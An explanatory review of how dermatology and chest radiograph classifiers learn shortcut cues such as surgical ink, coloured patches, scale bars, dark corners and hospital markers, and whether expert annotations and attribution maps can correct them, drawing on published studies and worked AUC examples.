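# Correcting shortcut cues in dermatology and radiology models with expert annotations

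## What is a shortcut cue, and how could an expert's mark correct it?

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image of a patient and returns a score for a diagnosis. In dermatology, the input is usually a dermoscopic image, a close-up photograph of a skin lesion taken through a dermatoscope (a handheld magnifier with its own light), and the score might represent the chance of melanoma. In radiology, a common input is the chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, with scores for findings such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples rather than from rules written by doctors.

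Image classifiers sometimes rely on features that are not signs of disease. Surgical ink on the skin, chest drains, and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray have all misled classifiers, according to the survey of earlier work in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025). Doctors insert a chest drain to treat a collapsed lung, and popular collections of chest radiographs often include images taken after treatment, as *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) points out. A network that detects drains will therefore detect many collapsed lungs, but it will do badly on newly arrived patients who still need a diagnosis and have no drain yet.

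One remedy is to have clinicians mark the relevant or irrelevant parts of the training images, and to train the network to base its predictions on the relevant parts.

### Learning from labels alone

Each image in a training set has an image-level label, which gives a diagnosis for the whole image but no location. These labels can be derived only indirectly from the image. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* notes that the labels in ChestX-ray8, a large public collection of chest radiographs, came from text mining.

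The network has many adjustable values, called weights. For each image, it computes a score p between 0 and 1. A loss function measures how far p is from the label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, equals −log p if the patient has the disease and −log(1 − p) if not, so a confident wrong answer produces a large loss. The training procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

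The loss depends only on the score and the label. Suppose one network scores melanoma from the pigment pattern of the lesion, and another from a ruler lying next to it. If the two give the same scores, they have the same loss, so training does not favour the first. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a network that has to separate landbirds from waterbirds. The network receives images and labels but no information about what defines either kind of bird, so it can use the water in the background to tell them apart.

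A shortcut cue is something in an image that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Some cues reflect correlations in the world, such as water in the background of waterbird photos. Others arise from how people collected the data, for instance if only the waterbird photos carry a photographer's signature. Medical images have both. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so even a fair sample of treated patients would contain that correlation. A hospital's marker on an image predicts pneumonia only because some hospitals happened to contribute more of the pneumonia cases than others.

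*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives two reasons why a network would use the ruler when the melanoma is in the same picture. Training tends to settle on whatever is easier to learn, and the cue can be less noisy than the real sign. For example, rulers vary less in appearance than melanomas.

### Why a good test result can hide a cue

Three measures recur in this field. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. Both depend on a threshold, the score above which a case counts as positive. The AUC ("area under the curve") needs no threshold and is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores above a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

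For example, a model might score two patients with a disease 0.9 and 0.6, and three patients without it 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The diseased patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a diseased and a healthy patient (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. At a threshold of 0.5, the sensitivity is 100% and the specificity is 67%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 changes these to 50% and 100% but doesn't change the AUC. As a rough guide, *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, a comparison of chest X-ray classifiers, counts any AUC above 0.8 as excellent.

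Whether such a number is meaningful depends on where the test images came from. An internal test uses new images from the hospitals or archive that supplied the training data. Researchers typically split one collection at random and keep part of it for testing. An external test uses images from a held-out site, meaning a hospital or archive that supplied no training images.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of a shortcut that internal tests miss. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three rules give the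 right answer on new images with the same layout, so testing on those images can't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position.

As an invented medical example, suppose hospital A contributes 100 radiographs, 40 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B contributes 100, 5 of them with pneumonia. A network that recognises the hospital and ignores the lungs gives every image from A a high score and every image from B a low one. Counting ties as half, its AUC is about 0.75. A random split leaves both hospitals in the test set, so the internal test also gives about 0.75. At a third hospital, where no image carries either hospital's marker, every patient gets the same score and the AUC is 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues describe a real pneumonia classifier that identified hospital systems almost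 perfectly, using cues such as a metal token on the scan.

The drop in performance can be large in practice. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on COVID-19 cases from one source and healthy cases from another, a common mixture early in the pandemic. The networks did well on the internal test but lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from a region of Spain. A shortcut cue could cause such a drop, but so could a difference in how "positive" is defined at the two sites. To check for this, the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, and the gap remained.

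External tests can also miss a shortcut cue that exists at both sites, because the classifier can use it to score well on both tests. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about equally well in either dataset. If the same sex has more COVID-19 at both sites, relying on sex can therefore raise the external score. So a drop in performance at a held-out site is stronger evidence of a problem than a steady score is evidence that there is none.

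### Attribution maps

An AUC is a single number, so it does not show which cue a network relies on. To find out, researchers often compute an attribution map (or saliency map), a picture of how much each part of an image contributed to the output, as calculated by a chosen method.

The simplest method, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) proposed for image classifiers, uses input gradients. For every pixel, it calculates how much the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly, then draws the pixels with large values as bright. The resulting map has the full resolution of the image but tends to be noisy and can be unspecific. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) observed in *Grad-CAM* that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, pixel-level methods produced nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog".

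Their own method, Grad-CAM, works further inside the network. A convolutional network (the standard kind for images) turns the picture into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM takes the last stack and computes how strongly the score depends on each grid, averaged over all positions. It then adds the grids together, weighted by those averages, and keeps only the positive values. The result is a heat map that is specific to one diagnosis but blurry. In the networks of the original paper, the map had 14 × 14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell is 16 pixels across, so the map can fail to show a thin ruler mark.

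Both kinds of map are estimates. An input gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in brightness, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the ruler, the one a dermatologist would rather know. The methods also disagree with each other. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) shows five relatives of Grad-CAM applied to one network and only one radiograph, of an enlarged heart, and the highlighted areas differ markedly in place and size. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, used 2,430 chest radiographs to compare how stable three networks' maps stayed during training. InceptionV3 ranked first with one mapping method and DenseNet201 with another, although all three networks had AUCs above 0.99.

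Attribution methods disagree largely because they compute different quantities, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues. This disagreement makes shortcut cues harder to identify. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) trained a network on handwritten digits with a square in the corner that indicated the digit. The square reduced the network's accuracy from 98.8% to 78.9%, so the network was certainly using it, but the Grad-CAM map in their printed example showed nothing there. A map that highlights the correct region can also mislead. *Mask of Truth*, which covered parts of medical images, found with retinal photographs that a network may focus on the correct region without using the correct feature in it.

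### What an expert can mark

An expert annotation is a region, box or outline that a clinician draws on an image, in addition to the diagnosis. It can mark either the disease or an area to ignore.

Friedrich and colleagues think it is usually easier to say what is wrong than what is right, and a ruler is easier to point out than the exact pixels that make a lesion malignant. But penalising a network for using one cue leaves the others available. When they penalised a network for using the coloured patches in a collection of skin images, they noticed in its maps another likely cue that they had not known about, the dark corners of the photographs. Rewarding a network for using the lesion, in turn, does not stop it from also using the ruler. On pictures of clothing with a decoy square, a reward method called HINT had an accuracy of 58.2%, compared with 58.3% without correction and 89.1% when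 the squares were absent.

A mark that shows which part of an image is relevant can also show which parts to ignore. If a dermatologist outlines the lesion, the model can be trained to ignore everything outside the outline, including rulers, ink and corners. However, this also excludes any real evidence in the surrounding skin.

Annotations also differ in detail. An image-level label gives no location. A box is quick to draw but includes some of the area around the lesion. Even for a perfectly round lesion, about a fifth of the box is not lesion. An outline follows the border and takes longest to draw. Even boxes are rare in most collections. *Deep Mining Generation of Lung Cancer Malignancy Models from Chest X-ray Images* reports that a radiologist drew boxes for only a small subset of the images in ChestX-ray14, the successor to ChestX-ray8.

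### What has to be true for a mark to work

An expert's mark can correct a shortcut cue only if someone knows of the cue, the cue has a location in the image, the mark is correct, and changing the model's attribution also changes its decision.

Shortcut cues can be hard to find because attribution maps, the obvious tool for finding them, can be unreliable. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in training images, including a hospital tag on hand X-rays, and confirmed that the networks relied on them. The maps could confirm a visible tag that the researchers already suspected, but they did poorly with a blurred background and sometimes highlighted a planted cue in networks that did not use it. In a companion study, 200 participants judged dog-breed classifiers, and those who had not been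 warned about the cue could not detect it with any of the tools provided. An outline around the lesion partly avoids this problem because nobody has to name the cues outside it.

An expert's mark needs a location, so experts can't mark cues that are properties of the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that two such cues, overall sharpness and contrast, separated the COVID-19 images from the rest in COVIDx, a public collection of chest radiographs.

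Experts' marks may themselves be inconsistent. *CheXseg* (2021) compared a network's outlines on chest radiographs with those of radiologists, scoring both by their overlap with a reference. For three findings, the network's outlines overlapped the reference more than the radiologists' did, by 156% for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). Experts probably draw the borders of such findings differently, and the network had learned the habits behind the reference. Sloppy marks may be tolerable, at least in toy problems. Friedrich and colleagues found that incomplete marks on the digit images raised accuracy by 19.6 percentage points with one penalty method, RRR ("right for the right reasons"), compared with 19.9 for complete marks, though two other methods lost at least half the benefit. With another penalty, CDEP (contextual decomposition explanation penalization), even arbitrary marks raised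 accuracy by 17.8 points, compared with 18.2 for correct ones. An improvement after training with marks therefore does not prove that the content of the marks produced it.

The whole method depends on the last assumption. Training can push a network's attribution map towards the marked region, but the map is only an estimate of what drives the decision, so it can look better while the decision stays the same. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks with expert masks on medical images and found no strong link between how well the maps matched the masks and how well the networks performed on differently distributed data. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured changes in both the map and accuracy on small pictures of clothing with planted cues. Methods that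 constrain the map moved up to 14 percentage points more of the attribution onto the clothing, on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points once the cue no longer predicted the label. Using the same masks to remove the background before training raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This helped most with patches and backgrounds, which a mask can remove, and less with a colour cast over the whole image.

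## Which irrelevant cues have skin-lesion classifiers used?

Researchers have found skin-lesion classifiers that respond to surgical ink, coloured patches, scale bars and the dark corners of photographs. The evidence is stronger for some of these cues than for others. The most convincing evidence comes from interventions, where researchers add or remove the cue, leave the lesion unchanged and check whether the score changes. A correlation between the cue and the diagnosis in the training images shows only that a network would benefit from using the cue. A heat map (an attribution map laid over the image) is weaker evidence still, for the reasons given earlier, and is mostly useful for deciding what to test next.

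### Surgical ink

Before removing a lesion that looks suspicious, a doctor may mark the skin around it with gentian violet, a purple-blue dye, so photographs with ink in them tend to show lesions that someone already suspected. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Julia Winkler and colleagues measured how the ink affects a classifier that had European approval as a medical device and was trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. They photographed 130 pigmented lesions (107 benign moles, or nevi, and 23 melanomas) with and without ink on the skin, and also cropped the images by hand to remove the ink.

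| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Benign moles flagged, of 107 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 | 17 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 | 58 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 | 3 |

This design compares each lesion with itself, with and without ink. If the researchers had instead used inked and ink-free photographs from an archive, the inked lesions would probably have looked more dangerous, and higher scores for them might have been correct. Here the patient, lesion and diagnosis stay the same, so the 41 extra false alarms can come only from the ink or from small differences between two photographs of the same spot. There is no obvious reason why those differences would consistently raise the scores.

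The AUC fell much less than the specificity because the ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas. Adding the same amount to every score would not change the order of the lesions, so the AUC would stay the same however many moles crossed the threshold. A study that reported only the AUC would have made the ink's effect look minor. In a clinic, the AUC could also be lower than 0.922, because only some photographs have ink and an inked mole can score higher than a melanoma without ink. The experiment never mixed photographs with and without ink.

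The cropped images produced 3 false alarms, compared with 17 for the original ink-free photographs, so cropping must have done more than remove ink. It may also have removed other distractions or made the lesion larger in the frame. Comparing the first two rows is therefore a fairer way to measure the ink's effect. The rise in sensitivity represents only one more detected melanoma.

Winkler and her colleagues suggest that ink was more common around the melanomas in the training images and that the network learned the association. Their input-gradient heat maps also highlighted the blue markings. The intervention establishes that ink changed this network's scores, but the explanation from the training data, though plausible, is unconfirmed.

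### Coloured patches

Most research on skin-lesion classifiers draws on the ISIC Archive, a public collection that the International Skin Imaging Collaboration gathers from clinics around the world. Some of its photographs show a brightly coloured round or oval patch stuck to the skin beside the lesion. In the ISIC images used for the CDEP experiment, these patches are correlated with the benign label, since about half the benign images contain one and none of the malignant images do.

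In a set of 10 malignant images without patches and 100 benign images, 50 of which have a patch, a model that detects only patches would reach an AUC of 0.75. It would give one low score to the 50 images with a patch and one higher score to the other 60. Of the 1,000 possible pairs of a malignant and a benign image, 500 include a benign image with a patch, so the malignant image correctly scores higher. In the other 500, neither image has a patch, so the scores tie, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore (500 + 250)/1,000. If the model flags every image without a patch as malignant, its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 50%.

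The patch can also inflate the AUC of a model that does look at lesions. Suppose half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones have patches. A model has an AUC of 0.80 on the images without patches and always ranks patched images as least likely to be malignant. It ranks half of the malignant-benign pairs correctly every time and the other half correctly 80% of the time, so its AUC on the whole collection is 0.90. At a clinic that doesn't use patches, its AUC would be 0.80, even if the lesions were no harder to diagnose.

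In *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal* (2024), Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues describe how Nauta and colleagues tested whether a classifier relied on patches. Nauta's team trained VGG16, a standard network, on ISIC images in which only benign lesions had patches. They then pasted patches into images that had none, and erased patches from images that had them by inpainting (filling a region with invented skin). The network based its benign classifications partly on the patches, and pasting a patch next to a malignant lesion led to significantly more misdiagnoses. This evidence is more complete than the ink study's because the researchers controlled both the correlation in training and the presence of patches in testing. The error is also more dangerous, because a patch can make a network classify a cancer as benign, while ink leads to unnecessary checks for healthy people.

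### Rulers and scale bars

The best-known report of a skin-lesion classifier using rulers as a cue comes from the developers of a Stanford model that matched 21 dermatologists in 2017 after training on nearly 130,000 images. Co-developer Roberto Novoa said in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor* that the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion cancer if the picture included a ruler, because images with rulers in their collection were more often malignant. He gave this as an example of bias in the data, without an experiment or figures. Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, including Novoa, wrote in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (2018), a reply to two letters, that the clinical value of such tools depends on how well they generalise across diagnostic settings.

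Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* later reported that a network trained to diagnose malignant lesions was actually looking for the ruler. That is a stronger claim than Novoa's remark supports. His account rests on a correlation and a developer's observation, and a ruler can raise the score of a network that also uses features of the lesion.

Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) provided better evidence in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*. They used the same 130 lesions and digitally added scale bars, the small printed rulers that some dermatoscopes leave in the image. One set of images had no bars and six sets had bars in different manufacturers' styles, for a total of 910 images. They tested these on Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images. Adding a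 bar digitally isolates the cue even better than drawing on skin, because it needs no second photograph and leaves every pixel outside the bar unchanged.

Without a scale bar, the network had a sensitivity of 87.0%, a specificity of 87.9% and an AUC of 0.953. Four of the six bars significantly reduced specificity, to between 0% and 43.9%, while the other two did not. With the bar that reduced it to 0%, the network flagged all 107 benign moles as melanoma and still missed at least one melanoma, since its sensitivity never exceeded 95.7% with any bar. Two bars also significantly lowered the AUC, one of them to 0.520, which is close to chance. Scale bars are therefore several cues rather than one, and a test with one manufacturer's bar is weak evidence of another's effect.

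### Dark corners

A dermatoscope has a round lens and a photograph is rectangular, so the corners often come out black. The amount of black depends on the zoom, the device's calibration and any later cropping. These factors are unrelated to the lesion, except that a large lesion may prevent the doctor from zooming in far enough to remove the black corners.

Dark corners are strongly correlated with melanoma in the ISIC archive. Pewton and colleagues started from a collection of ISIC images with equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions. To build a balanced test set of images with dark corners, they had 2,062 melanomas but had to add 1,493 images of other lesions, so the collection itself supplied only 569 of those. They also report that Sies and colleagues tested Moleanalyzer-pro on images with small, medium and large dark corners and on control images. Small and medium corners made little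 difference, but large ones significantly reduced specificity.

Pewton and colleagues trained one network on 6,126 images without dark corners, and others on the same images with artificial corners added. They then tested all the networks on 4,124 images with real dark corners. Training with artificial corners improved the results, especially the share of benign lesions correctly classified as benign. The researchers conclude that the network had learned to ignore the corners instead of treating them as a sign of melanoma. Ordinary validation would not have revealed the difference. In an earlier version of the study, Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) reported AUCs of 0.88 to 0.89 for all three networks on validation images of the same kind as their training images.

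The first network's training images contained no dark corners, so it can't have learned to associate them with melanoma. It must have been reacting to something unfamiliar, perhaps because a dark area at the edge of an image resembles part of a large dark lesion. By the definition used here, the corners were not a shortcut cue for that network, though they had the same effect as one. The same doubt applies to the pasted scale bars and, to a lesser extent, the ink. An intervention proves that the network's output depends on the object, but to show that the network learned this from a correlation, one must also know what was in the training images, as Nauta's team did.

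Heat maps suggest that classifiers use many other objects. Cassidy and colleagues, whose work Pewton and colleagues summarise, found that Grad-CAM heat maps for a wide range of networks trained on ISIC images highlighted air pockets, hair, immersion fluid and rulers. But in an earlier study, when Pewton and Yap removed dark corners from images, the maps shifted strongly towards the lesion while accuracy stayed about the same.

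### Hiding the lesion

All these tests require someone to think of the cue first. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, instead removed the lesion and measured how well a network could still classify the images. They used 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. First they blacked out the lesion but kept its outline. Next they covered the outline with a black box, and finally they enlarged the box to at least 250 × 250 pixels, about 70% of the 299 × 299 image. They made each change to both the training and the test images, so the network could learn from whatever was left.

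A year later, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated the tests with a uniform background. They replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images, so the surroundings were identical in every picture. The AUCs were:

| State of the lesion | ISIC | ISIC, uniform background | Trained on ISIC, tested on Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
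| Visible | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.835 |
| Blacked out, outline kept | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 |
| Under a box | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 |
| Under a box of about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 |

As a check, Bissoto and colleagues also gave the network entirely black images, and the AUC was 0.50. This suggests that the network was getting useful information from the images with the large box. They attribute it to traces of how people took the pictures, and they call it shocking that the result beat the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists had achieved in a separate study. The dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images, which weakens the comparison. On the Atlas, a standard checklist that dermatologists use reaches 0.917.

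The second column of figures suggests where some of the signal came from. With a uniform background and the lesion under the large box, images differ only in the position and size of the box, and the AUC is still 0.598. Boxes could exceed 250 pixels to cover a larger lesion, so a very large box indicated a very large lesion. Size is in principle a real sign of melanoma, but Bissoto and colleagues point out that photographers follow no guideline that would keep sizes comparable between images. The remaining gap, from 0.598 to 0.711, comes from the strip of skin and photographic clutter around the box.

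The last column shows another external test that failed to detect a cue both sites share. A network trained on the largely hidden ISIC images did just as well on the Atlas, 0.715 against 0.711.

The hidden-lesion tests change the training data. They show that the surroundings contain enough information to beat chance, but not how much a network uses that information when it can see the lesion. The top row gives a closer measure of that use, with a uniform background lowering the score by 0.048 on ISIC and 0.064 on the Atlas. These drops are still an upper estimate of the harm from irrelevant cues, since healthy skin around a lesion can give a doctor legitimate context. *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset* (2020) extended the tests with masks that preserve the lesion's shape and found no improvement over masks that hide it. That fits the near-identical ISIC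 results of 0.773 with the outline kept and 0.771 with the box.

Bissoto and colleagues inspected all 3,466 images by hand and recorded seven kinds of artefact: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. Each correlated only modestly with malignancy. The network might have combined many weak cues, but the researchers thought it more likely that it relied on subtle differences in equipment or procedure. People can't see these differences, so a clinician could not mark them on an image.

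The researchers found Grad-CAM too coarse, so they also looked for the images that a trained network treated as most alike. The network responded to oval silhouettes, which could come from dark corners, a gel bubble, an ink line or the edge of a large lesion. It had not learned dark corners and ink as separate features, so an annotator who marks only the ink would leave much of the cue in place.

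Bissoto and colleagues tested what happens when the artefacts do predict the diagnosis. They built "trap sets", in which the correlations between artefacts and diagnosis are amplified in the training images and reversed in the test images. Networks that had done very well in training fell to AUCs of 0.526 and 0.447 on the test images. The second figure is worse than guessing, as expected if a network relies on a cue that has been reversed. The experiment manipulates the correlation directly, but the correlation in its training images is much stronger than in the ordinary archive.

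The ISIC images came with expert annotations that map five features dermatologists look for, such as pigment networks and streaks. When Bissoto and colleagues gave the network these maps as an extra input alongside the photograph, its AUC did not improve. However, they tested this only within ISIC, where a network that ignored the maps and relied on the background would have scored just as well.

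### Audits from 2026

Most of these experiments are several years old and mainly concern convolutional networks. Two audits from 2026 examine a different kind of cue, the patient's sex or age. For *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) assembled training sets from 35,884 ISIC images, controlling the proportions of men and women or of younger and older patients. The gaps between the sexes came mainly from imbalances in the training data. Younger patients got the most accurate results whatever the mix, so rebalancing the data would not have fixed that gap. The researchers note that surgical markers might become associated with such groups, but they did not vary the markers.

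Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, examined a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small tiles. They used five datasets, including ISIC2019. For each image they compared attribution maps from three models: the audited model, an attribute model trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as sex, and a balanced model trained to predict the diagnosis from data balanced for that attribute. They counted a region as a likely shortcut where the audited model's map resembled the attribute model's map more than the balanced model's map could explain. Each dataset contained several distinct patterns with different error rates, and averaging over all images would have hidden the differences. Suppressing the suspect regions inside the network while amplifying the relevant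 ones generally narrowed the gaps between patient groups. The method needs attribute labels in advance, so it would not detect an unlabelled cue, such as a ruler.

Neither audit adds ink, a patch or a scale bar to an image. The false-alarm rates from 2019 and 2021 apply only to the networks that Winkler's team tested. They can't be carried over to a current product, a dermatology foundation model (a large network pretrained on a broad collection of skin images) or a vision-language model (which answers questions about an image in words). Each would need its own paired test, but the test can be small. The scale-bar study used photographs of 130 lesions and six bars to paste into them.

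## Which irrelevant cues have X-ray classifiers used?

X-ray classifiers have used the markers that technicians place beside the patient, the patient's position in the frame, traces left by the scanner, and tubes that doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Many of these cues reveal which hospital produced the image. Researchers have edited radiographs less often than skin photographs. More of the evidence comes from comparing hospitals, and this evidence is harder to interpret.

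### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) supplied 112,120, Mount Sinai Hospital 42,396 and the Indiana University network 3,807. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept Indiana as a held-out site. The AUCs were:

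| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the bottom row, the pooled network scored 0.931 on the mixed test set but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two halves of that set. The mixed score is higher because about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the images without pneumonia did. Among all pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without, roughly 73% have the pneumonia image from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A network can rank all of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital and giving Mount Sinai images higher scores. Zech and colleagues found that ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

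Suppose the pooled network ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ranked images from the same hospital with the modest skill it showed there. It would correctly order the 73% of pairs with a positive image from Mount Sinai and a negative one from NIH, 80.5% of the pairs within Mount Sinai (18% of the total), and 73.3% of the pairs within NIH (7%). It would get the remaining 2% wrong. Its AUC would be about 0.93, which matches the 0.931 it scored on the mixed set. This doesn't prove that the network ranked images by hospital, because a network that looked only at lungs would also get many of the pairs from different hospitals right. But the 0.931 isn't evidence of more diagnostic skill than the network's AUCs of 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH.

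At Indiana the pooled network had an AUC of 0.815, well below its 0.931 on the internal, mixed test set but above both networks trained at a single hospital. Pooling therefore mainly made the internal test misleading and did no visible harm at Indiana. When the researchers set the threshold on each test set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, specificity was 70.6% on the mixed set and 23.0% at Indiana, so a hospital that relied on the internal figure would expect false alarms for 29% of patients without pneumonia and get them for 77%. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUC runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

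### Changing only the prevalence

These hospitals differ in more than their pneumonia rates, so Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied the rates deliberately. They drew five collections, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every collection, 5% of the patients had pneumonia and the rate was the same for men and women, so only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. They then trained a network on each collection and tested it on new images from both hospitals and from Indiana.

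The third column below gives the calculated AUC that a network would reach on the two-hospital mix if it could identify only the hospital.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
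| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal, the network did about equally well on the internal test and at Indiana. As the rates moved apart, the internal AUC rose by as much as 0.16, but performance at Indiana did not improve. The internal gain appeared whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so it was probably not caused by something peculiar to one hospital's patients or labels. The Indiana scores also fell as the imbalance grew, perhaps because the network learned the hospital cue in place of some real signs of pneumonia. Both the decline and this explanation are less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

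### How far the hospital's signature spreads

A network can use the hospital as a cue only if it can identify the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images, over 99.9% of each. For Indiana, which had far fewer training images, it was correct 95.6% of the time.

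They then made activation maps, a relative of Grad-CAM that divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and shows how strongly each cell indicates a given hospital. The corners stood out, and in individual images the map highlighted the laterality marker, a metal token that technicians place in the frame to show left or right. Each hospital had its own style of token.

The hospital signature appears to extend well beyond the token. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 cells each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such cells. The researchers suspect subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images. Each cell also takes in information from the surrounding image, so the map probably overstates how much an isolated patch would reveal. Even so, it suggests that a clinician who marks the token would leave most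 of the signature in place, a problem discussed in a later section.

### Scanners and routines within one hospital

An X-ray classifier can pick up irrelevant cues even when it is trained and tested at a single hospital. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department both used portable X-ray machines, yet a network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Zech and colleagues later found that the departments had machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

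In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tested how much patient and hospital details affect a network's diagnosis. Their networks could identify the scanner model from a hip X-ray with an AUC of 1.00, and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUC of 0.79. A network trained to detect fractures scored 0.78 on a random test set. When the researchers selected test images so that fractures were equally common across patient traits, its AUC fell to 0.67. When they also balanced the scanner, the priority flag and other details of hospital routine, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. Balancing may have left a harder set of images, but a network that could recognize fractures should still have scored above chance.

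Nobody could draw a box around a priority flag, because it is not an object in the picture. It presumably shows up through other things, such as which machine the hospital used or how ill the patient was.

### COVID-19 detectors

For many COVID-19 detectors, the positive and negative images came from separate sources, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Joseph Janizek, who helped investigate these detectors, calls this worst-case confounding. He said in a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School that it lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

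DeGrave, Janizek and colleagues trained networks on 408 COVID-19 radiographs, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, and negative images from NIH. The networks' AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 on the Spanish images mentioned earlier. The researchers expected fewer cues in the Spanish collection because one research team had published both its positive and negative images, and all the images came from the same region. But networks trained on that collection did similarly badly on the first dataset, where their AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Smaller networks, which some researchers had thought less prone to learning cues, did no better.

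DeGrave and colleagues computed attribution maps to find the cues. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should. They also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, and laterality markers, arrows and other annotations that occurred only in the COVID-19 source. Radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19 in those places. The researchers think the edges, diaphragm and heart indicated how the patient was standing and whether the beam came from the front or the back.

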